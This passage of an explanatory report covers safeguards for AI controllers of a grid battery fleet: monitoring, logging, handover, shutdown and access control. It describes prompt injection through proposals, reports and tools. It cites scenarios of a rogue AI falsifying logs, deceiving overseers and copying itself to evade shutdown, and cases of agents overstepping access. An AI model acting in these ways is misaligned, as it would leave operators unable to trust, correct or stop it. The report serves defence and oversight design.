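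AI reviewers all read the same proposal, even if they are very different models. He and Yu note that an attacker could hide instructions in the proposal or its supporting documents that persuade the reviewers to approve it. A power-flow simulation doesn't have this weakness because it takes only numbers as input. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different methods or sensors to reduce shared failures, and a simulation works very differently from a language model.

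The poor result for fixed rules is a weak argument for replacing conventional checks on a grid, because those rules checked only the form of each request, whereas a shield calculates its physical effect. An AI reviewer should therefore be able to veto commands the shield has accepted, but never to overrule the shield's rejections. The reviewer's mistakes would then mostly waste money or cause delays. If it wrongly rejected 3.1% of safe commands, the battery fleet would miss about nine of its 288 daily updates and follow its last approved plan each time.

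## Monitoring the AI and running without it

A command check evaluates commands one at a time, so it can miss a gradual decline. For example, a meter may become slightly less accurate each month, or the AI may start proposing unsafe commands ten times as often as before. Engineers use monitoring to detect such patterns over hours or months. It is most useful if they have decided in advance what response each warning should trigger, up to taking control away from the AI.

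### What to watch

The battery fleet could have five kinds of monitoring, with thresholds like these.

| What to watch | Fault it can reveal | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Line loading, frequency and stored energy, from meters the AI doesn't use | A wrong reading, or batteries that ignore commands | If two meters differ by more than 3%, use the more cautious reading and send a crew |
| The AI's commands | Output that swings back and forth for no clear reason | Hold the output and alert the operator |
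| The share of commands that the check rejects | A change in the AI, the grid or the check | Alert at ten a day, and switch to the fallback controller after six in a row |
| The AI's input data | Conditions unlike those in its training data | Narrow the AI's limits, then switch to the fallback if the conditions last |
| A watchdog signal, which the AI must send regularly | A crashed program or a lost connection | Switch to the fallback after two missed signals |

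Separate meters matter most, because an AI could distort the other evidence. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that gives its owner falsified logs, so the owner's monitoring shows nothing wrong. A meter with its own wiring would still show the real load on the shared line. If one meter read 5% low, comparing it with a second would also reveal the discrepancy, but not which meter was wrong.

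Watching the commands over time can reveal problems that no single command would. If the AI raised the fleet's output by 300 MW and lowered it again every few minutes, each step could stay within the ramp limit, but the swings would still wear out the batteries and force other power stations to compensate.

The rejection rate needs a baseline. If the check normally rejects 1% of the AI's 288 daily updates, it rejects about three a day. Ten or more in a day would happen by chance only about once in three years if rejections were independent. They probably aren't, because a single difficult evening can cause several, so ten rejections should alert someone but not trigger a handover. A week without any rejections probably means the check has stopped working, and an engineer can test it by sending a command it should reject.

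Engineers can test for unfamiliar inputs by comparing them with the training data. If the coldest day in that data was −6°C, a forecast of −15°C should raise a warning. The test should also check combinations, since the training data may include cold evenings and windless evenings but none that were both. It has to run outside the AI, which may not detect unfamiliar inputs itself.

CISA and its partners also warn that models can drift as the process around them changes. Each input may still look familiar even though the AI's model of the grid is outdated. Engineers can detect this by comparing predictions with results. If the AI's average error in forecasting demand rises from 2% to 4% over a year, it probably needs retraining, even if no alarm has sounded.

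A watchdog is a timer that triggers an action unless a program keeps resetting it. A small background routine could keep sending the reset signal after the part of the AI that makes decisions has frozen. The AI should therefore send the signal with each new set of commands and include the time of the measurements those commands are based on. Even then, the signal shows only that the AI is running, not that its decisions are good.

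### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a monitor checks the AI after every update, and a real fault is present in one check in 10,000. The monitor detects 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over 10,000 checks, it will produce on average 0.99 real alarms and 99.99 false ones, so about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false.

In general, if p is the share of checks with a fault, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is:

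dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

For the battery fleet, 10,000 checks take about five weeks. The operator would get roughly three false alarms a day and one real alarm every five weeks, and would probably stop investigating alarms long before the real one came.

Better detection would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught every fault would give about 100 false alarms for each real one. Engineers have to lower the false-alarm rate, for example by raising an alarm only when a second monitor with different sensors agrees. If the second monitor is as good as the first and their errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one per 10,000 checks, and about half of all alarms are real. However, the pair misses about 2% of faults, compared with 1% for a single monitor.

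Errors are rarely independent, though. A storm can produce strange readings on both sets of sensors. If a tenth of each monitor's false alarms came from such shared causes, there would still be about eleven false alarms for every real one.

A monitor with many false alarms can still be worth having if the response causes little disruption. For example, the system could automatically hold the fleet's output for five minutes at every alarm, three times a day. Calling an engineer in at night should require stronger evidence. The share of real alarms also rises when faults are more common. If a newly installed model had a fault in one check out of 100, half of the same monitor's alarms would be real, so it makes sense to watch a new version more closely in its first weeks.

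### What a decision log has to contain

If the shared line overloads at 18:05, investigators will want to know why the AI chose that output at 18:00. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains that AI behaviour is hard to reproduce because it depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on the model, which may itself give varying results. A log that records only the command is therefore not enough. For each decision it should contain:

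- the inputs exactly as the AI received them, with the time of each measurement
- the model version and its settings
- for a language-model agent, the prompt, stored notes, retrieved documents and tool results
- the command the AI proposed, the check's verdict and the command that reached the batteries
- the limits and bypasses in force, and anything an operator did
- the equipment's response, according to the separate meters

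With a narrow trained controller, investigators can load the archived model, give it the logged inputs and confirm that it produces the same command. Then they can change one input at a time. If correcting an outdated reading from the line meter makes the overload disappear, they have probably found the cause. An agent may act differently on a second run, so investigators depend more on the original record. The agent's later explanation of why it acted is weak evidence, because it may sound plausible but have little to do with what happened.

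Storage is not much of an obstacle. If the battery AI reads 2,000 eight-byte numbers for each update, a year of inputs takes up about 1.7 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The archived models and an agent's documents take more space, but still not much for a utility.

Even so, few utilities seem to have such records. One expert told Wilden (2026), in the October 2026 article *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not work out afterwards which information an AI had used, what it did or why. Wilden lists outputs that nobody can audit as one constraint on wider use of AI. This is one expert's judgement, not a count of utilities, though others in the industry have made similar claims.

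Eric Swidey, whose company sells frameworks for AI decisions and so benefits from concern about them, points out that a supplier may have retrained a model three times before an auditor asks about one of its decisions. He gives the example of an AI that reduces 10,000 daily network events to 500 alerts, leaving the utility unable to explain why the AI dismissed the other 9,500. An AI controlling a battery also makes a decision when it does nothing while a line overheats, so the log should record every control update, including those that change nothing.

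Swidey also recommends records that nobody can alter. For the batteries, the log should be on a separate machine that accepts new entries but no edits. The command check and meters should write to it directly, because if the AI wrote the only record of its own commands, investigators couldn't rely on that record.

The utility may not hold all the evidence either. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot notes that the organisation that has to explain an automated decision often lacks the records to do so. The article is about decisions such as hiring and credit, but a utility that rents its model from a supplier has the same problem. Its contract should require the supplier to keep old versions of the model and make them available after an incident.

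### The San Francisco blackout

When monitoring finds a serious fault, the equipment needs a safe state to go to. A forklift can usually just stop, but a battery fleet that stops suddenly can take 1,000 MW off the grid, and a car that stops in a junction blocks the traffic behind it.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asked remote staff to confirm that it could proceed and waited for an answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

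This worked for the first few hours. In a filing to California's utility regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that requests for confirmation rose sharply at about 5 pm, staff fell behind, and some cars remained stopped at dark junctions. The company suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

The city's transport authority, SFCTA, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but the filing lists 829 vehicles in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA's figure therefore seems to count stops, not cars. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% of the 1,593 stops ended when the car drove on by itself, which is consistent with SFCTA's count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

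Even so, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble. That seems right. Stopping to request help is a reasonable rule when one car has trouble, but the whole fleet relies on the same staff, and the blackout caused trouble for many cars at the same time.

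Such a system can fail quickly when requests surge. Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff it has per car, so the numbers in this example are invented. If 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 cars a minute, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to answer. The average workload over a year would not reveal this problem.

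Stopped cars can also make recovery harder. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Remote assistance that treats each car separately may handle that badly. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Those changes address blackouts, but other events can also affect many cars at once. In November 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and the company paused service (Campbell 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Before the next storms, it paused all service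 in the city from 4 am on 23 November (Barmann 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

A utility could copy the simple precaution of pausing the AI early. If forecasters expect a cold snap more severe than any in the battery AI's training data, the utility could switch to the fallback controller the afternoon before, when the grid is calm and staff have time to deal with problems.

### Handing over the batteries

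Saman Zonouz, a researcher quoted in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), says the aim should be a grid that keeps operating safely even if its AI fails or an attacker compromises it. For the battery fleet, that requires a handover in a fixed order:

1. Hold. A device outside the AI blocks its commands, and each battery keeps its present output.
2. Transfer. The fallback controller takes over from that output and moves the fleet gradually towards the day's approved plan.
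3. Confirm. The operator checks that the batteries obey the fallback and no longer obey the AI.
4. Restore manual operation. A person takes over the decisions that the fallback can't make, such as whether to change the plan.

The system has to block the AI's commands before it starts the fallback. Otherwise both would be sending commands at once, and one could raise the output while the other lowered it.

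Holding is safe only for a limited time. For example, a fleet discharging at 1,000 MW with 250 MWh left above the evening reserve can hold for ten minutes before it needs the remaining 83 MWh to ramp down. The hold also needs the same two exceptions as the ramp limit, one for each battery's own frequency response and one for an overload on the shared line.

The fallback should be an ordinary program that follows the plan, protects the reserve and keeps the shared line within its rating. It needs its own meters, and it shouldn't use the AI's forecasts, because those may have caused the handover. It also needs its own ramp limit, because the AI may have taken the fleet up to 300 MW away from the plan. Jumping straight back could remove 300 MW from the grid at once, making the frequency fall initially at about 0.06 Hz per second. With a limit of 100 MW a minute, the return takes three minutes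 at most.

Operators shouldn't skip the third step when the screen shows "fallback", because the screen may show only which controller the software has selected. The operator should make a small change through the fallback and check that the separate meters respond. If ten batteries don't respond, the utility has 50 MW outside its control, and a crew may have to set the switches at those sites to local operation.

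If the network fails, none of this can happen centrally, so each battery should store a copy of the day's plan and follow it after ten minutes without a valid command. All 200 batteries may switch to the plan at the same time, so each also needs to stay within its share of the fleet's ramp limit.

Any operator on shift should be able to start the handover without asking permission, since an unnecessary one costs only some trading income. Returning control to the AI needs more care. Someone should know what went wrong first, and the AI could start with 20 batteries and get the rest over several days. NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance*, a summary of advice from CISA and its partners, recommends including AI in incident response plans, and such a plan should contain a procedure like this one.

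### How long a person needs

The batteries' electronics, rather than a person, should handle a sudden drop in frequency. For slower problems, an operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is happening, decide what to do and do it. If those steps take one, five, two and two minutes, the fallback has to work unattended for ten minutes. Designing it to last several hours would be safer, because a storm that makes the AI unreliable will probably also keep the operator busy elsewhere.

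A person who takes over suddenly may also misunderstand the situation. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. The aircraft was still flyable, but one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, and the crew never recovered from the stall. All 228 people on board died less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. French investigators recommended regular practice in flying by hand, including at high altitude.

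In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle the hardest moments, while removing the practice that would have prepared them. New York's utility regulator cited a related risk in a September 2026 order, utilities' "growing dependency" on AI systems, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

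Operators can keep their skills by running the fleet without the AI on planned days, but these need to be frequent. If twelve operators share the job, one manual shift a month gives each of them only one a year. For each to practice every three months, the utility needs four manual shifts a month, or 48 of the year's 1,095 eight-hour shifts. It would lose some of the AI's benefit about 4% of the time, which seems worthwhile, especially as the same shifts test the fallback.

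Planned shifts without the AI will mostly fall on quiet days, so operators also need a simulator to practice for bad ones. Trainers can record how long each person takes from the alarm to the first correct action. The utility should design the fallback around the slowest times, not the average, because it can't choose who will be on duty when a real alarm sounds.

### Taking away control or cutting the power

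All of this removes the AI's control of the batteries and leaves its computers running. Cutting power to the computers is usually worse for a grid controller, because the batteries keep following their last command until something else takes over. If the fallback runs on the same server, it goes off too and can't take over. Leaving the AI on but disconnected also preserves evidence.

AI that runs in a remote data centre may have no obvious off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't shut them down. OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdown procedures for severe problems. The German broadcaster DW points out that the "kill switch" in Ted Lieu's federal bill isn't a physical switch.

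Cutting the electricity still has a following as a last resort. The Brown University white paper by Colgan and colleagues, published in October 2026, examines whether US authorities could do it if an AI had escaped its owner's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. The paper places the option at the end of a six-step ladder:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
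|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it from networks and cancel its logins | Developer or cloud provider | It has logins that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached |
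| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data-centre companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
| Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the computers running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Much of the difficulty is legal. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer because of what its computers are doing to people far away. Officials could probably get a court order eventually, but the AI might copy itself elsewhere first.

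Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes much less computing than training it, so there are many possible sites, often small ones. On-site backup power could then keep the data centre running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. A sudden disconnection could also disturb the grid. 404 Media reports that when one data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid covering 13 states, lights flickered from Washington to Chicago. On the 30 GVA grid in the battery example, losing a 1,000 MW data centre would initially raise the frequency by about 0.2 Hz per second.

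The white paper mainly considers a fairly narrow scenario, in which a moderately dangerous AI runs on computers that officials can identify and no developer can shut it down. In a national catastrophe, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power would not work if the AI could move to new computers faster than anyone could issue an order. The scenario is hypothetical, so the paper is better evidence about the law than about how likely such an emergency is.

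One of its arguments is that the steps on the ladder may not fail independently, because a capable AI could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, falsify their monitoring or compromise the computers that carry it out. This applies directly to the battery fleet, so a utility should be able to block the AI's commands with a switch that doesn't depend on any system the AI can reach. The utility needs no court order for that, because it owns the batteries and the command link.

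## Controlling who can command the AI and what it can reach

A forklift's key controls who can start the truck, but not how that person drives. Keeping keys away from untrained people prevents some accidents. In December 2023, an untrained, unauthorised driver was loading concrete blocks into a trailer in Britain when the forklift nudged a stack of them onto a man's legs. The man lost a foot and part of his left leg, according to British Safety Council's *Firm pleads guilty after untrained forklift driver causes amputation*. The British code of practice quoted in Forkliftaction's *Limit access to trained personnel only* warns employers never to leave keys in unattended trucks.

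But an authorised driver can still take risks. HSE's *"Wonderful, kind and generous man" killed in forklift truck incident* describes a company where many employees rarely wore seatbelts on forklifts and nobody enforced the rule.

An AI controller's login resembles the key, except that an outsider can take over an AI without ever having its login.

### Three kinds of takeover

An intruder who steals the AI's credentials or breaks into its server can send commands in its name. The batteries can't distinguish these commands from the AI's own.

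An outsider can also mislead the AI without taking over an account, by changing what the AI reads. A false price could lead the dispatch AI to sell energy at the wrong time, and instructions hidden in a maintenance report could lead a language-model agent to request a bypass. Zonouz's laboratory at Georgia Tech has shown in several studies that false data can trick AI systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cybersecurity agency (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker who controls a minor tool that the agent uses can get the agent to approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did approve the payments.

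In the remaining case, no outsider is involved, and the AI uses access that its task doesn't require. The same guidance describes an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates because they require a restart. The Claude models that worked around restrictions on websites are real examples.

| Takeover | Battery example | Controls that help most |
|---|---|---|
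| An outsider seizes the AI or its account | An intruder copies the dispatch AI's credentials and sends commands | A separate identity, short-lived credentials, separated networks |
| An outsider steers the AI through its inputs | A false price makes the AI empty the batteries before the evening peak | Few permissions, two-person approval, checks on incoming data |
| The AI uses access beyond its task | An agent finds that it can edit the ramp limit, and raises it | Few permissions, separated networks, a key switch |

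Better passwords help only with the first row. In the other two, the AI itself sends the command with valid credentials. Restricting permissions helps in all three cases because it limits what anyone can do through the AI.

### A separate identity with few permissions

If the dispatch AI logs in with an operator's account, it can do everything the operator can, and the log won't show which of them sent a command. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys (secret numbers a computer uses to prove its identity). The company keeps a register of approved identities and denies access to all others. Some older industrial devices can't check identities themselves. For these devices, MITRE ATT&CK's *Access Management* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of cyberattacks and defences, describes a gateway that checks users before they reach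 the device.

The batteries should accept the AI's settings only after the command check has approved and digitally signed them. The signature is a code that nobody can produce without the check's own key. The AI's identity would be valid only at the command check, so an intruder who stole it could submit proposals there but couldn't send anything directly to a battery.

Each identity then gets only the permissions its job requires:

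| Item | Dispatch AI | Language-model agent | Operator | Protection engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Read | Read a copy | Read | Read |
| Daily plan | Read | Draft | Approve | Read |
| Battery output | Propose, through the command check | No access | Set by hand, or start the fallback | No access |
| The AI's limits | Read | Read | Read | Change, with a second engineer |
| Relay settings | No access | No access | Read | Change, with a second engineer and a physical key |
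| Relay bypasses | No access | No access | Read | Approve, for a limited time |
| Decision log | No access | No access | Read | Read |

Neither AI can even read the list of bypasses, because an optimising controller could learn to exploit them. Nobody listed in the table can change the permissions. A security administrator who has no access to the batteries should do that.

The system has to check permissions at every command. Suppose engineers take the 40 batteries on the shared line out of the AI's control at noon for maintenance. If the system last checked the AI's permissions when it started up at midnight, the AI could still command those batteries all afternoon.

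Permissions also tend to accumulate. An engineer might give the agent access to battery output for a week's trial and forget to remove it. Comparing the table with the real settings every month would catch this.

The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Their guidance mainly concerns language-model agents, so it doesn't rule out a narrow dispatch model. But it supports limiting the agent to drafting the daily plan.

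### Credentials that expire quickly

A stolen password works for as long as it remains valid, which may be years. The US standards agency NIST notes that many AI agents exist only briefly, and that their credentials should be equally short-lived. The dispatch AI runs all the time, but it could still receive a new credential with each five-minute update, and the old one could expire after ten minutes. Some standards also tie a credential to a key that its owner holds, so a stolen copy doesn't work without the key.

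Short-lived credentials don't stop an intruder who controls the AI's server, because the server keeps receiving new ones. Even a single credential that lasts ten minutes gives an intruder a long time to act on a grid. But the ramp limit and the 300 MW band around the daily plan restrict an intruder as much as they restrict the AI, provided the stolen account can't change them.

The utility also comes to depend on the service that issues the credentials. If that service fails, the AI loses control within ten minutes. This is acceptable for the batteries because they follow their stored copy of the day's plan after ten minutes without a valid command.

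### Two people for actions that are hard to undo

An operator can correct most dispatch commands within minutes, but a faulty software update on all 200 batteries might take weeks of site visits to repair, and a deleted log may be impossible to recover. ASD's ACSC and its partners want a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse before the agent takes them, and they want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The utility should require two people to approve the most serious actions.

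The second approval is useful only if the second person checks the request. Both approvers should therefore look at the original request and the equipment's readings, not at a summary written by the AI. They should also use separate computers, because an intruder on a shared one could supply both approvals.

The two-person rule should cover actions that weaken protection or are hard to reverse, but not emergency actions that make the equipment safer, such as blocking the AI's commands.

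### Separated networks and one-way links

A stolen credential is much less useful to someone who can't connect to the equipment. In August 2026, US agencies warned that hackers were preparing AI-generated scripts to use against industrial controllers and scanning the internet for ones they could reach (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The batteries' controllers should therefore not be reachable from the public internet.

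Inside the utility, engineers divide the network into zones, such as offices, AI, control and protection, and allow only listed connections between them. Suppose an intruder climbs the fence at one of a fleet's 200 battery sites and plugs a laptop into the network. The intruder may gain control of 5 MW if that site can communicate only with the control centre, but might reach all 1,000 MW if the sites share one open network. Attackers have already targeted distributed energy systems in Poland, according to the security company Dragos (ProcessOnline, *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact*, 2026).

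A data diode physically lets data pass in only one direction, for example through an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners, explains that a wrong software setting can't make such a link two-way. A diode suits an AI that only forecasts demand. It also lets the utility keep monitoring the batteries from outside after cutting every other connection during an attack.

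The dispatch AI needs a path for its commands, so an outbound diode isn't enough. NCSC advises against adding an inbound diode with software to sort what comes in, which largely recreates a two-way connection. It also says that monitoring, analytics and business systems shouldn't be able to control equipment directly. The dispatch AI should therefore have its own zone, apart from the utility's other AI tools.

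A better path for commands is a gateway that accepts only one kind of message, containing a time and 200 numbers between −5 and +5, one for each battery's output in megawatts. It would reject files, text and requests to change a setting. A compromised AI could still send bad numbers, which the command check and limiters would have to handle, but it couldn't use the gateway to log in to a relay.

Similar checks help less with data coming into the AI. If prices and temperatures arrive only as numbers, nobody can hide written instructions in them. But a false price looks just like a true one, and a data diode will pass both. Comparing two independent forecasts would catch some false data. The utility relies on its limits on the AI's actions to reduce the harm from the rest.

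### A key switch for the protection settings

The relay's settings should have the strictest control, because the relay has to work when the AI, the command check and the limiters have all failed. One solution is a key switch on the relay. When the switch is locked, the relay keeps protecting the line but rejects new settings, even from someone with an engineer's login. The switch can't be turned remotely, so an engineer has to collect the key and travel to the substation to change a setting.

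This works best if the switch physically blocks the change. If the switch only signals the relay's software to block it, someone who has altered that software may be able to bypass the switch.

Key switches also make settings slower to change. An engineer can easily visit the one relay on the shared line, but would need five working weeks to visit all 200 batteries at an hour each. Staff would probably leave the switches unlocked to avoid those visits, much as drivers leave keys in forklifts. It seems better to fit key switches where settings rarely change and mistakes matter most, such as on the shared line's relay. Two engineers could approve changes to the batteries' ramp limits remotely and try them on a few batteries first.

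### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers broke into a safety system designed to shut down a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they moved through the plant's office and control networks and installed malicious software, now known as Triton, on the safety controllers. The software gave them complete remote control of the safety system. The US government has attributed the attack to a Russian state research institute.

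Bugs in the attackers' malware, Triton, caused several controllers to detect a problem and shut the plant down safely, and the investigation that followed found the malware. Without those bugs, the plant might have kept running normally with protection that would fail when needed. The usual reliability calculations would have greatly understated that danger because they assume hidden faults arise at random.

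The plant's controllers had a key switch, but it was in the position that allows new programming. Locking it beforehand would have made the Triton malware much harder to install. Once installed, though, Triton worked whatever the position of the key, according to the US government analysis quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2018).

The FBI recommends isolated networks for safety systems, locked cabinets, regular checks of who has the keys, and one-way gateways for any data that leaves. It also recommends an alarm that alerts operators whenever a key is in the programming position. The alarm is probably among the cheapest of these measures, and it would have drawn attention to the switch left in that position at this plant.

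These measures protect the battery fleet's relays from the fleet's own AI as well as from intruders. If there is no network path from the AI's zone to the relays, a dispatcher or agent that goes beyond its task can't change the relay settings.

### How much AI helps attackers

Triton worked only on one model of controller running particular software versions, so its makers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment. Lack of such knowledge has limited many other attackers. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) discusses roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and those attackers differed from the rest in understanding it well enough to break it. One intruder destroyed the refrigeration compressors of an Israeli food producer, whose engineers spent most of a week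 rebuilding the system.

AI could provide some of the missing knowledge. In October 2026, the security company Frenos published tests of ten AI models, which it did not name. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps towards a given objective. They made 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan:

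| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Best three of the ten | About 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best non-US open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos tested planning, not execution, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed against a real plant and its defenders. The company also sells security, so it has an interest in alarming results, and nobody can easily repeat the test without the models' names. But the scores may be too low. Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said better tools could have helped the models.

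The 36.2% figure may be the most worrying for a utility because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so no supplier can cut off an attacker who uses one. If attempts were independent, three attempts would produce at least one successful plan about 74% of the time. An attacker without expertise would still have to recognise which plan would work.

There is some evidence that AI models can carry out attacks on industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen let AI models attack equipment in an isolated laboratory, where they met every objective in eight scenarios. After a compromise at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells security services. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body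 that does not, tested seven models on two simulated networks in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. One of the networks involved a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The models did better with more computing power, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, attackers used Claude and GPT models to help plan and carry out an attack on a Mexican water utility. They badly compromised its office systems and then tried to reach its operational technology, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* (2026).

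A utility should therefore not count on attackers being slow or ignorant of its equipment. If its security staff take 20 minutes to respond to an alarm, an attack as fast as the one in Booz Allen's laboratory would already have reached the control network. Real defences may slow an attacker more than that laboratory's did, but a data diode or a locked key switch is safer to rely on because it doesn't need anyone to respond in time.

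### Emergency access and remote suppliers

Every access control can also lock out people who need access. Login services can fail, as can the phone codes that many of them require. KBI.Media's *Break Glass Accounts* adds that ransomware may disable the tools staff normally use to recover. If any of this happened during a storm, an operator could be unable to take control of the batteries from a malfunctioning AI.

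Companies therefore keep emergency accounts, often called "break-glass" accounts after the glass on a fire alarm. StartISO's *Module 2*, a set of training notes on security for energy companies, suggests sealed envelopes in the control room, automatic alerts, a review after each use and regular tests. For the batteries, the procedure could be:

1. The operator opens a numbered, sealed envelope and writes down the time and reason.
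2. The account works from one control-room computer, without the central login service.
3. It lets the operator block the AI, start the fallback controller and set battery output by hand. It can't change relay settings or the AI's permissions.
4. Using it sets off the security team's most serious alarm, as NCSC recommends.
5. The computer records every command, and keeps its own copy if the network is down.
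6. Someone else reviews the record the next day and replaces the credentials.

Keeping the password on paper prevents software from reading it, as long as nobody also saves it in a file that an agent can open. The utility could test the account during one of its planned shifts without the AI.

Remote suppliers are a more frequent problem. The company that made the batteries may need to diagnose a fault at a distant site the same night. A permanent connection would be the quickest way to let it in, but would also give an intruder at the supplier a permanent route to the batteries. NCSC recommends opening supplier connections only when needed, and routing them through an intermediate computer that records what suppliers do. An operator could open a two-hour session for one battery site, so the supplier's technician could not reach the other 199. If the supplier were attacked, the utility could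 cut it off and keep working with other suppliers.

Repairs will sometimes take longer as a result, especially if they involve a relay whose key is in a locked cabinet. A utility that has cut its remote connections may need the supplier to send someone to the site, so NCSC advises checking in advance whether contracts cover such visits.

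## Testing the protected system and approving changes

Limiters, interlocks, command checks and access controls may each pass their own tests but fail in combination when an AI controls a live grid. A utility therefore has to test the whole system before giving the AI any control, and then extend that control in steps. It also has to decide which tests to repeat after a change, since a supplier can replace an AI model overnight.

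### From simulation to full control

For the battery fleet, the stages could look like this. The numbers are examples.

| Stage | What the AI controls | What engineers test | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A simulated grid | Storms, outages, price spikes and replays of past years | No breach of a safety limit in any run |
| Real hardware | Real relays and battery electronics, wired to a simulated grid | Timing, wiring, settings and deliberate faults | Every protection acts in time on every fault |
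| Running beside the operators | Nothing: its commands go only to a log | The AI's proposals on live data | A full winter in which the command check rejects every dangerous proposal and engineers can explain each one |
| Limited control | 20 batteries, or 100 MW | Handovers, lost communications and the operators' workload | Three months with no unexplained trip, and a successful handover by every operator |
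| Wider control | 60 batteries, then 120, then 200 | Effects that grow with the fleet | The same condition at each step |

A railway could follow the same order. It would first connect a real onboard computer to a simulated track, then let the AI propose speeds while a human drives, and finally let the AI drive one train on a closed line.

The simulated grid should not use the same model as the command check. If both contain the same wrong line rating, the test will not reveal the error.

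In the hardware stage, the simulator calculates the current on the shared line, and an amplifier feeds that current into the real relay. The relay's trip signal then goes back to the simulator. This can reveal faults that a software-only test would miss, such as a relay that takes half a second to act instead of a tenth.

When the AI runs beside the operators, it may base its proposals on conditions that its own commands would not have produced. If the AI would have discharged the batteries at 18:00 but the operators didn't, the real batteries are fuller at 18:05 than they would have been under the AI, and the AI bases its next proposal on that higher charge. Engineers therefore have to simulate how much stored energy would have remained if the batteries had followed the AI's commands.

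*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar problem with driverless cars. If a safety monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Researchers have to simulate what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on the simulation. The paper also shows why the log should separate dangerous commands that a check allowed from safe ones that it blocked. If a log records only that a failure occurred, an analyst can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious about the missing detail.

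Success with 20 batteries doesn't prove that the AI can manage 200. Twenty batteries barely affect prices or frequency, but the whole fleet can change the price that the AI reads five minutes later. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the resulting dilemma, in which only large-scale use can settle how safe the system is, but uncertainty about its safety is a reason not to start.

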